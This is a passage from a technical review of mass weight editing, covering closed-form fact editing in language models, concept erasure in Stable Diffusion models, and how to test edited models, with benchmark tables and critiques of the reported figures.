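Trimming can undo the cancellation that makes a joint solution work. For keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with residuals (1, 0) and (0, 1), the exact update has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Setting its smallest non-zero entry, −0.75, to zero leaves the first edit intact, but the second key now returns (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). The extra 0.6 is the full crosstalk from the first edit, which least squares had removed.

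The measured benefits are uneven. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, RECT improved MEMIT's specificity on both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. After 2,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100, it also raised efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 34.6 to 86.1 percent. PRUNE did worse than plain MEMIT on both models, and its efficacy on GPT-J was 0.2 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for MEMIT. In the BetaEdit experiments, which made one edit per update, RECT and PRUNE reached 84 and 88 percent efficacy on Llama-3-8B after 300 CounterFact edits, but both had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits.

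A related idea is to protect the dominant singular directions of the original weights. A singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of terms σ p qᵀ, each of which turns an input along q into an output along p, scaled by σ. Let the columns of Q₁ be the input directions with the largest σ, and those of P₁ the matching output directions. The filter

Δ → (I − P₁P₁ᵀ) Δ (I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)

leaves those terms exactly as they were. An input along a protected q still gives σp, and no edit can add anything along a protected p.

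Unlike AlphaEdit's projector, this filter depends on the weights and needs no sample of text. It also blocks any part of an edit that has to read or write along a protected direction. A large σ shows that the layer amplifies an input, but that input may never occur or affect an answer. A related method, CrispEdit, chooses its directions by how sensitive the model's abilities are to a change. Yang and colleagues object that a hard cut-off of this kind can still remove signals that an edit needs, as they found when they strengthened AlphaEdit's projector.

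### Running normalization

UltraEdit uses neither a covariance of ordinary text nor a list of earlier keys. It also skips the search for a value. One forward and one backward run of the model give the key h and the gradient g for each edit, both read at the position of the answer. Lifelong normalization turns them into h̃ and g̃, using the running mean μ and standard deviation. After N edits, a batch of n more updates the mean by

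μ ← μ + n/(N + n) · (mean of the batch − μ)

The requested change for edit i is −η‖h̃ᵢ‖²g̃ᵢ, where η sets the overall strength. With these changes as the columns of R and the original keys as the columns of H, the update is

Δ = R Hᵀ (HHᵀ + I)⁻¹

Ma and colleagues timed this at 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

Subtracting the mean matters because gradients from different edits share a common part. Suppose this part is a tenth as long as the part specific to each edit. Over 10,000 edits, the specific parts, if unrelated, add up to about √10,000 = 100 times the length of a single specific part. The common parts all point the same way, so they add up to 1,000 times that length. Ma and colleagues prove that the common part's share of an update shrinks as the running mean becomes more accurate. The remaining parts interfere only to the extent that the edits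 are related.

Normalization also sets the size of the updates. In *UltraEdit*, removing it cut average efficacy on three models from 84.5 to 36.2 percent after 20,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100. The edits had failed to take, because the updates were too small to change the answers. Ma and colleagues list scores for the three unedited models that also average 36.2 percent. On Mistral-7B with WikiBigEdit, they found 39.1 percent both before editing and after 20,000 edits without normalization. Freezing the running statistics, by contrast, did real damage and left efficacy at 1.1 percent.

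These are UltraEdit's results on Llama-3-8B, with edits made in batches of 100. Scores are percentages and measure whether the model gives the right answer, without comparing it with an old one.

| Benchmark | Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 20,000 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| ZsRE | 100,000 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| WikiBigEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
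| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| UltraEditBench | 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

The specificity scores don't show that unrelated behaviour stayed the same. On UltraEditBench, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, the unedited model gets 27.2 percent of the unrelated questions right. After editing, it scores 78.1, so about half of its answers changed from wrong to right. The edits may have taught the model the benchmark's short-answer style, or the unrelated questions may overlap with some of the 2 million edited facts. Either way, the measure can't detect harm to behaviour outside the benchmark.

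General ability is a better check, but nobody tested it at two million edits. After 20,000 ZsRE edits with UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B scored close to the unedited model on four tasks, including MMLU. Ma and colleagues found stable scores on five language tasks up to 30,000 edits. Even small updates add up. Two million edits in batches of 100 take 20,000 updates, and if these are perpendicular and equal in size, together they move the weights about 141 times as far as one update does.

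Ma and colleagues' own editor, StableEdit, warms up the running statistics on a few edits before the sequence begins. It also removes correlations between the components of the gradient instead of only rescaling each one. On Llama-3-8B, it raised efficacy after 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits from 69.0 to 72.4 percent.

### One method, many scores

AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B ranges from zero to almost 100 percent, depending on who tested it and how.

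| Source | Benchmark | Edits | Edits per update | Test | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CounterFact | 975 | 100 | Looser | 99.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | CounterFact | 2,000 | 100 | Looser | 98.9 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | CounterFact | 5,000 | 100 | Looser | 49.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | CounterFact | 10,000 | 100 | Looser | 72.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | CounterFact | 5,000 | 1 | Stricter | 0 |
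| Liu and colleagues | ZsRE | 10,000 | 1 | Stricter | 0 |
| *UltraEdit* | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Stricter | 74.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Stricter | 86.1 |

Batch size probably explains the largest gap. On ZsRE, making 10,000 edits one at a time takes 10,000 updates, while making 20,000 edits in batches of 100 takes only 200. The last two rows describe nominally the same experiment but differ by 12 points, so smaller gaps between papers mean little.

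Suresh and Hariharan's scores at 5,000 edits are doubtful. All four models scored between 48 and 49.3 percent, and GPT-J then rose to 97.8 percent at 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues found 95.9 percent on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under a harder test and with single edits. A fault in the 5,000-edit run is more plausible than a collapse followed by a recovery. Llama-3-8B's decline in general ability is easier to believe because it was gradual. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

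UltraEdit's scores conflict even more. Yang and colleagues used it to make 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, and measured 52.4 percent efficacy, 53.1 percent generality and 46.8 percent specificity. Under the looser test, these scores are close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

UltraEdit's efficacy and specificity, the first and last of these numbers, add up to 99. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects share the edited subject's old answer, and both tests compare that answer with the new one, so the two scores should add up to about 100 if a model treats the edited subject just like its neighbours. They add up to 97 for the unedited Llama-3-8B in the table from Fang and colleagues, and to 173 for AlphaEdit in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. UltraEdit had therefore changed the model's preferences without tying the new answers to the subjects it was supposed to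 edit.

Several differences could account for this. *UltraEdit* doesn't test on CounterFact, whose edits must replace facts the model knows with false ones. ZsRE, WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench use true answers, and the unedited model already gets a quarter or more of them right. The run was also short, with only ten batches for estimating the running statistics, and Ma and colleagues found that earlier edits help later ones. Yang and colleagues also put every prompt into a chat format, which may require a different η. Their setup seems to have hurt other methods too, since RLEdit scored 24.2 percent there and above 90 on ZsRE in the other two papers.

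Running UltraEdit on 20,000 CounterFact edits with plain prompts would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the 52.4 percent figure deserves attention from anyone planning to add refusals. A refusal has to override an answer the model would otherwise give, so CounterFact is probably a better guide to refusals than a benchmark of true facts.

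## Erasing many concepts from an image model

Concept erasure edits an image model so that it no longer draws a named person, object or style, such as Van Gogh's. Most published tests use Stable Diffusion, an open family of text-to-image models, and erase between one and 1,000 concepts. Closed-form editing can be easier in image models because the editor can often skip the slow search for a value and reuse the model's existing output for a word like "art" or "person".

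### How the model reads a prompt

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. A text encoder called CLIP first turns the prompt into text vectors, one per token. The denoising network, known as the U-Net, reads these vectors through cross-attention, which lets each patch of the image collect information from the words. Every text vector c passes through two matrices:

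k = W_k c and v = W_v c

Each patch has a query vector q. The network takes the dot product of q with each token's k, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and gives the patch the weighted sum of the v vectors. W_k therefore determines which parts of the image a word affects, and W_v determines what the word contributes there.

In attention, k is the "key" and v is the "value", but both are outputs of the edited matrices. The input is the text vector c, so c has the role that the key had when editing language models.

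These matrices are convenient to edit because in Stable Diffusion 1.x all information about the prompt reaches the U-Net through them. They are also linear, and because the text vectors don't change between denoising steps, one edit acts at every step.

### The update of Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give each concept to erase a substitute. An artist's name might get the output for "art", and "nudity" the output for an empty prompt. Their method, UCE, also takes a list of concepts to preserve. Let cᵢ be the text vector of a concept to erase, cᵢ* that of its substitute, and pⱼ that of a preserved concept. The new matrix W′ minimises

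Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ) = W (Σ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ)

Subtracting W (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ) from both sides leaves the weight change Δ = W′ − W:

Δ = W Σ (cᵢ* − cᵢ)cᵢᵀ · (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The residual of each edit is W(cᵢ* − cᵢ), so this is MEMIT's formula with a list of preserved concepts in place of the covariance of ordinary text. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve one vector along each axis, which adds λ times the identity matrix to the matrix being inverted.

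To see what the list does, suppose the text vectors for Van Gogh, Monet and Cézanne have length 1, each pair overlaps by 0.8, λ is 0.1, and someone erases Van Gogh. The table gives the share of the erasure that each painter receives.

| Painter | Nobody preserved | Monet preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 91% | 81% |
| Monet | 73% | 14% |
| Cézanne (never listed) | 73% | 42% |

Listing Monet protects Monet well and Cézanne partly, and it makes the erasure of Van Gogh a little weaker.

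*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that UCE's error on preserved concepts can never reach zero. The proof can't hold in every case, because the edit doesn't affect a preserved vector at right angles to all the erased ones. Preserved concepts that overlap with erased ones do have some error, but it can be small. With λ at 0.01, Monet would receive only 2 percent of the erasure. Keeping the error this small becomes hard once the listed concepts outnumber the dimensions of the text space.

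### One text space for every layer

All 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.x receive the same text vectors, which have 768 components each. Two concepts with similar vectors therefore overlap in every layer, and editing more layers doesn't provide more than 768 independent directions. In a language model, each edited layer has its own keys, so spreading edits over several layers can separate two edits that collide in one layer.

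Gandikota and colleagues tested the limit with 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. They then generated images from 30,000 everyday captions in the COCO dataset and scored them with FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real photographs, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
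|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.6 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.1 | 30.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.5 | 16.8 |

With 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, a matrix generally can't satisfy every request exactly. If the vectors were random, least squares would make about 77 percent of the change requested for each erased artist. Yet the total was 1,000 for every edited model, and the model broke only when the erased share was large. Preserved concepts conflict only with erased ones, since the original matrix already satisfies all the preserved ones.

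The length of the preservation list matters just as much in comparisons between papers. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also report FID on 30,000 COCO captions for UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Test of UCE | Concepts edited | Concepts to preserve | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
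| Gandikota and colleagues | 100 artists | 900 artists | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 artists | 100 artists | 14.0 | 77.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 140 names of objects | 200 object classes | 13.9 | 138.4 |

The arithmetic of refusals may explain this. Artists' names probably share a direction in the text space, and every erasure pushes that direction towards the same substitute, "art", while the preserved names counteract the push. If n erased and m preserved names all share the direction, an artist on neither list receives about n/(n + m) of a full erasure. That is 10 percent for 100 erased and 900 preserved names, but 50 percent for 100 of each or 500 of each. The two tests with equal numbers ended with similar FIDs, 77.7 and 72.4. This is a rough estimate from a few results, but it implies that a limit of "100 concepts" for UCE is informative only alongside the number of preserved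 concepts.

A long list of concepts to preserve also helps when few are erased. When Gandikota and colleagues erased only 10 artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep artists on neither list nearly unchanged.

UCE has also been tested with different kinds of safety edit in the same matrices, a test that is missing for language models. Gandikota and colleagues combined erasing artistic styles with moderating nudity and balancing the genders of people drawn for 35 professions. The combined edit reduced images with nudity by 58 percent, compared with 49 percent for the nudity edit alone. The professions' average deviation from an equal gender ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.27, close to the 0.22 reached by the gender edit alone. Balancing one profession changes the gender ratios of others, so the program adds each profession to the preservation list once its ratio is close enough to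 equal.

### Training each erasure and fusing them by formula

A text vector contains information about the words around it, so erasing a word's own vector may not remove the concept. Lu and colleagues replaced the text vector for "puppy" with the one that marks the end of the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

Their method, MACE, removes this leftover information before erasing the concept itself. To erase "airplane", it first changes the projections so that the other words in "a photo of an airplane" give the outputs they would give if the prompt mentioned the sky instead. This step uses a least-squares formula much like UCE's.

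MACE then trains a separate adapter for each concept, a low-rank change Δᵢ to the attention matrices. The training uses eight generated images of the concept and reduces attention to the concept's name in the parts of the image where the concept appears. It focuses on the later denoising steps, which fill in details. Early steps determine only that there will be a face, and changing them to erase Bill Clinton could affect images of everyone else named Bill.

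A second formula combines the adapters. It looks for one matrix W* that treats each concept's text vectors e as that concept's adapter would, and preserved vectors p as the original model would:

minimise Σ ‖W*e − (W′ + Δᵢ)e‖² + λ Σ ‖W*p − Wp‖²

Here W′ is the matrix after the earlier step. Like MEMIT, MACE uses training to find the desired outputs and least squares to store them together.

Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and kept another 100, then measured how often a face detector recognised each group. The table gives the results in percent as the parts of the method are added one by one.

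| Version | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Correction of surrounding words only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Adapters added, combined by a weighted sum | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| Adapters fused by least squares | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| Training focused on later steps as well | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Replacing the weighted sum with least squares almost doubled the recognition of retained celebrities but made the erasure less complete. The choice of training steps mattered about as much. Some of the apparent crowding in the matrix may therefore come from imprecise targets, which no fusion formula can correct.

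After MACE erased 100 artistic styles, the model had an FID of 12.7, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.0. Its CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 to 29.5, so the images still looked good but matched their captions slightly less closely. Lu and colleagues found that the balance between erasing some celebrities and retaining others worsened as the number erased rose from 10 to 100, and they warn that this could limit attempts to erase thousands.

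### Editing the text encoder instead

Xiong and colleagues avoid the 768-component bottleneck by editing an earlier part of the model. Their method, EMCID, applies MEMIT's formula to the feed-forward blocks of the CLIP text encoder. Each block has its own keys, which have 3,072 components. By default, EMCID spreads every edit over 11 of the encoder's 12 layers.

This method again searches for a value for each concept. It uses 200 steps of gradient descent to find a vector that makes the encoder's summary of the prompt match its summary of the substitute, and makes the U-Net predict the same noise as it would for the substitute. The search takes up to 92 seconds per concept on one graphics card, so 1,000 concepts could take about a day in sequence, or much less in parallel. Combining 300 finished edits takes less than 10 seconds.

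One test corrected 140 names for which Stable Diffusion generates the wrong image, such as "snowbird", which should produce a junco. The next table compares the two methods. Its middle columns give the change in an image classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

| Method | Corrected names | Objects not edited | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 13.9 |
| UCE | −3 | −75 | 138.4 |
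| EMCID | +57 | −14 | 15.0 |

EMCID also erased up to 1,000 artistic styles with hardly any change in general image quality, while UCE had ruined the model by 500 styles. A 14-point drop for unedited objects is still substantial, though an FID of 15.0 barely reflects it.

A larger edit list still has to include aliases. After Xiong and colleagues erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model could still reproduce *The Starry Night* from its title, so the painting needed its own edit.

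### Protecting fewer concepts more strictly

SPEED keeps the edits in cross-attention but confines them to directions that preserved concepts don't use, as AlphaEdit does in language models. If the preserved text vectors span a space of rank ρ, the number of free directions is

768 − ρ

Each independent concept on the list removes one direction, so 768 independent concepts would leave none. Treating weakly used directions as free, as AlphaEdit does, causes leakage. Li and colleagues found that this leakage grew as they lengthened the list.

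SPEED shortens the list of concepts to preserve. It first computes the update that would erase the targets without protecting anything, then measures how much that update would change each concept on the list. It drops the concepts that would change less than average. To protect text vectors close to those of the remaining concepts, it adds slightly altered copies of them, shifted along the directions that W reduces most. It also holds the outputs for the token that starts every prompt and for the empty prompt exactly constant, because every image depends on them.

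When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with the original null-space method, images in four other painters' styles had an average FID of 50.4 against the unedited model's images. Holding the two constant outputs fixed reduced this to 48.2, shortening the list reduced it to 38.0, and adding the altered copies reduced it to 29.4. At least in this test, a shorter list protected other painters better because it left more room in the formula to protect the concepts at risk.

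They also compared methods on the celebrity test. "Erased" and "retained" are the percentages that the face detector recognised. The FID again measures the change from the unedited model's images, here for 1,000 COCO captions, so it can't be compared with the FIDs measured against photographs.

| Method | Celebrities erased | Erased | Retained | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 10 | 0.2 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 1.5 s |
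| MACE | 10 | 1.6 | 87.7 | 37.3 | 207 s |
| SPEED | 10 | 1.8 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 3.8 s |
| UCE | 100 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 185.5 | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 100 | 4.8 | 80.2 | 50.4 | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 100 | 5.9 | 85.5 | 45.0 | 5.0 s |

The unedited model scored 89.7 percent on the retained celebrities. Each score comes from 500 images, so the gap between SPEED and MACE could be chance at 10 celebrities but is probably real at 100. SPEED's clearer advantage is that it erases concepts faster, since it needs no training.

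### Sparse weights and larger models

On larger models, the usual difficulty has been to erase anything at all, even though more dimensions should make room for more edits. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) compared methods on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model whose text vectors have 2,048 components. Its attention projections contain 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After an attempt to erase Van Gogh's style with UCE, a classifier still recognised it in 86 percent of images. With SPEED, the figure was 92 percent. Both methods left other styles almost unchanged.

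Novello and Tonello attribute the weak erasure to the larger matrices, which spread information about a concept redundantly over many weights. Making UCE's erasure term stronger didn't help. Another possible cause is that SDXL also receives a summary of the prompt by a route outside cross-attention, and these edits don't change that route.

Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective:

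UCE's objective + λ Σ |wₐᵦ|

This penalty pushes 80 to 90 percent of the cross-attention weights to exactly zero. The edit can no longer be solved in one step, so SPACE repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes. Unlike most editing methods, SPACE penalises the size of the weights as well as the size of the change, so it also removes much of the original weights.

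The extra force affected the results. The table gives the percentage of SDXL images in which the classifier recognised each style after an edit to erase Van Gogh's style.

| Style | Unedited | UCE | SPEED | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100 | 86 | 92 | 72 |
| Monet | 100 | 94 | 94 | 88 |
| Picasso | 100 | 98 | 100 | 58 |
| Warhol | 98 | 96 | 96 | 74 |
| Hokusai | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

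SPACE erased more of Van Gogh than UCE did, but it damaged Picasso more than it erased Van Gogh. Similarity between the painters can't fully explain this, because Picasso stayed at 92 percent when SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together. The damage may therefore depend heavily on λ.

SPACE removed nudity more effectively than UCE. On prompts that often lead SDXL to produce nudity, the unedited model generated 61 images with exposed body parts, compared with 37 after UCE and 16 after SPACE. Novello and Tonello tested only a few styles at a time, so SPACE's results don't show how many concepts can be erased from a sparse matrix.

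### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum W + Δ with a product QW. The matrix Q is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

They based this choice on a small experiment with the prompt "cat". Halving the weights of the key and value projections had little visible effect. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column independently ruined the image. They conclude that the direction of the columns encodes a concept, while the angles between columns maintain general image quality. One prompt is limited evidence for this broad claim, though they cite earlier work that agrees with it.

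For a single concept, the method minimises

‖QWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖QWC₀ − WC₀‖²

where the columns of C₁, C* and C₀ are the text vectors to erase, their substitutes and the vectors to preserve. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and a singular value decomposition solves it. If the decomposition of

W(C*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ

is USVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ. With many targets, matching each one to its own substitute creates conflicting demands. The method then works with the whole space that the targets span and the whole space that the substitutes span, instead of with individual pairs. It erased 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds, and Sun and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods both at erasing and at preserving.

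Concepts still compete for directions under the rotation Q, which acts on the outputs of W. In some layers of Stable Diffusion 1.x, these outputs have as few as 320 components. If the preserved concepts' outputs span all 320 dimensions, only Q = I leaves every one of them unchanged, and it erases nothing. The formula then has to trade erasure against preservation, as UCE's does, although it can't stretch or shrink any output.

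### Damage to similar concepts

The equation for r (k · x) predicts that an erasure will do the most harm to concepts whose text vectors are similar to the erased concept's. Cartoon characters provide a simple test. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. The table gives the FID between images of other characters before and after the edit.

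| Character | UCE, one erased | UCE, three erased | SPEED, one erased | SPEED, three erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 19.1 | 29.2 | 16.8 | 21.4 |
| Hello Kitty | 27.9 | 38.2 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

Both methods did more damage when erasing three characters than when erasing one, but the increase was less than half as large with SPEED. The damage didn't grow steadily with SPEED, which changed both characters slightly more with two erased than with three.

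Erasing many concepts can also damage the general category they belong to. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing "person" as more celebrities are erased. All celebrities share the features of a person, so suppressing one celebrity after another also suppresses those features. Erasing many bird species has the same effect on "bird".

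To prevent this, they sort the concepts into groups and train one adapter per group instead of one per concept. An adapter is a product AB of two thin matrices. They fix B so that it gives zero for the text vectors of the group's category, and train only A. If the category is "person" and e is one of its text vectors, then ABe = 0 for any A. They then fuse the groups' adapters with a formula like MACE's.

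Tu and colleagues tested this by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content from one model while retaining 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. Recognition rates are in percent.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Retained celebrities | Retained objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.9 | 7.8 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 18.5 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 9.2 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 18.4 |
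| Concept hierarchy | 7.5 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 17.9 |

The three models had nearly the same FID, a measure of general image quality, but the share of retained objects they could draw recognisably differed by up to 17 percentage points. The 65.0 percent figure is a little uncertain because another table in the paper gives 61.5 percent for the same method. The test erased everything at once, so the results don't show how much of the harm to objects came from erasing celebrities.

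Another way to protect neighbouring concepts is to choose the direction of the erasure more carefully. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) computes this direction relative to the covariance of the concepts to be retained, much as C⁻¹ steers language-model edits away from common directions. The method changes the attention values while the model runs, not the weights.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

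A method that erases 1,000 artistic styles doesn't necessarily have ten times the capacity of one that erases 100 celebrities. Celebrities are probably the easiest to erase by the usual test, which counts an edit as successful if a detector no longer recognises the face, even if the image shows a stranger or no face. Lu and colleagues found that two methods that fine-tune the model often produced images with no face.

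Researchers have not established a comparable threshold for counting a style as erased. They usually report how far the match between image and prompt has fallen. With MACE, the CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 29.6 to 22.6 for 100 erased artists. Styles also seem to need smaller changes than objects. Xiong and colleagues edited four encoder layers to erase styles and 11 to erase objects.

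Objects tend to have synonyms, which a good erasure also covers. Lu and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, such as "cat" and "airplane", one at a time. On average, UCE reduced recognition of the erased class from 98.6 to 13.5 percent, and of its synonyms from 83.6 to 23.2 percent. MACE reduced them to 8.5 and 10.5 percent, respectively. Results varied widely between classes. After erasing "airplane", UCE still produced a recognisable airplane in 40 percent of images.

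How well the model could draw a concept before the edit also matters. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable cassette player only 15.6 percent of the time and a French horn 99.6 percent of the time. Erasing either counts as one concept, although erasing the cassette player removes much less ability.

The test by Tu and colleagues is therefore probably a better guide for a mixed safety list than any of the larger counts. It covers only 64 concepts, and even with the best method in the table, the model failed to produce a recognisable image for about a third of the objects it was meant to keep.

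### Newer image models

Editing cross-attention relies on text vectors that stay fixed while the image forms. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image tokens attend to each other in every block. The text vectors therefore pick up information from the image and change between blocks and between steps. "Van Gogh" no longer has one key, so an editor has to choose which of many vectors to edit or find an average that works for all of them.

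Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3. In their sample images, the target is gone and another subject is intact. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that SPEED can erase 100 concepts from that model.

Some other recent models build an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE's formula works for any design with linear cross-attention projections, so it can carry over to token-by-token models that have them. MACE can't, because its training relies on denoising steps. The tests described here with 100 or more concepts used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the limits they revealed may not apply to models that have wider text vectors and turn prompts into images differently.

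## Testing the edited model, and storing edits elsewhere when it fails

Checking each edit right after making it catches edits that never worked, but it misses most of the problems that appear as edits accumulate, because later edits can undo earlier ones and damage answers unrelated to any edit. A model can also do well on one kind of test and fail another, so a test plan needs several kinds.

### Old edits and close neighbours

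Testing only the newest edit does not show whether earlier edits still work. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, made 100 ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, one at a time. With ROME, the newest edit scored 93.3 percent, but the score for all the edits so far was 52.3 percent. With MEMIT, the newest edit scored 87.7 percent, but almost none of the earlier ones still worked.

An average over the whole list can hide the same problem. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 84 percent over the full list but 71 percent on the first 100 edits. A tester should therefore retest every edit and report the results by age, since the oldest edits on a safety list may well be the most important.

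Tests of side effects need prompts close to the edits as well as unrelated ones. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B on each of two benchmarks. The side-effect questions in ZsRE are unrelated to the edits, while those in WikiBigEdit share subjects with them. After the AlphaEdit edits, the model's answers matched the unedited model's on 74 percent of tokens in ZsRE and 19 percent in WikiBigEdit. The edits also differ between the benchmarks, so the shared subjects may not explain the whole gap.

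Because this test compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, it also avoids a problem with UltraEdit's published specificity scores, which can rise when editing teaches the model a benchmark's style. On ZsRE, the answers of a model edited with UltraEdit to unrelated questions matched the original's on only 54 percent of tokens after 1,000 edits and 42 percent after 10,000.

For a list of refusals, the close neighbours are harmless requests on the same topics, such as first aid for poisoning. For an image model, they are similar styles and objects.

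### Letting the model write its own answer

The usual ZsRE score is the share of tokens in the expected answer that are the model's top prediction when it is given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the expected answer is "New York City" and the edited model would generate "Los Angeles". The model gets "New" wrong, but once it is given "New", it easily predicts "York" and then "City". The edit scores 67 percent, even though a user would see none of the right answer.

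*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same edited models in several ways. The table gives the scores, in percent, for MEMIT on GPT-J with edits made in batches of 16.

| Scoring method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 72.7 | 31.2 |
| New answer more probable than the old one | – | 86.6 |
| Expected answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 62.9 | 46.2 |

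On ZsRE, supplying the earlier tokens raised the score by ten points. The effect was larger for the unedited model, which scored 27.8 percent token by token and 6.6 percent in free generation. On CounterFact, free generation gave a higher score than the token-by-token test, probably because the answer counts anywhere in the text. The looser CounterFact test gave the highest scores, and MEMIT ranked first among four editors on it but third in free generation.

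Searching generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. When asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one edited model named the Italian Parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the test counted "Rome" as a correct answer. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common in outputs longer than about 30 tokens. On 200 answers that people had also rated, a language model acting as judge did slightly better than text matching.

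Testing refusals requires longer samples, because a model can begin with an apology and then give the dangerous answer. Tests of models that reason before answering need to include the reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next token, then revert to the old fact in its reasoning.

### General ability and safety

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact at a time and tested their knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. Most methods preserved general ability for only a few dozen edits, though PMET preserved it for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect".

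Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the batch-equivalent update has since made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with a loss of two points on MMLU. But an untried combination of model, editing method and list of edits could still fail as early as the 2024 models did, so ability tests should start within the first few dozen edits.

The type of test matters as much as the timing. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Lin and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B model after 100 MEMIT edits. It scored 22.9 percent on MMLU and zero on five tests that included coding and mathematics. Someone who saw only the MMLU score might have thought the model had retained some knowledge.

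Multiple-choice scores can stay high in a model that can't write coherent text. When Lin and colleagues made 100 ROME edits at layer 25, the perplexity of the model's text rose from 7.6 to 9,830, but its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, remained high. They gave the model eight solved examples and counted only the first token of its answer, so it could still pick the right letter. At least one ability test should therefore require the model to write several sentences or a working program.

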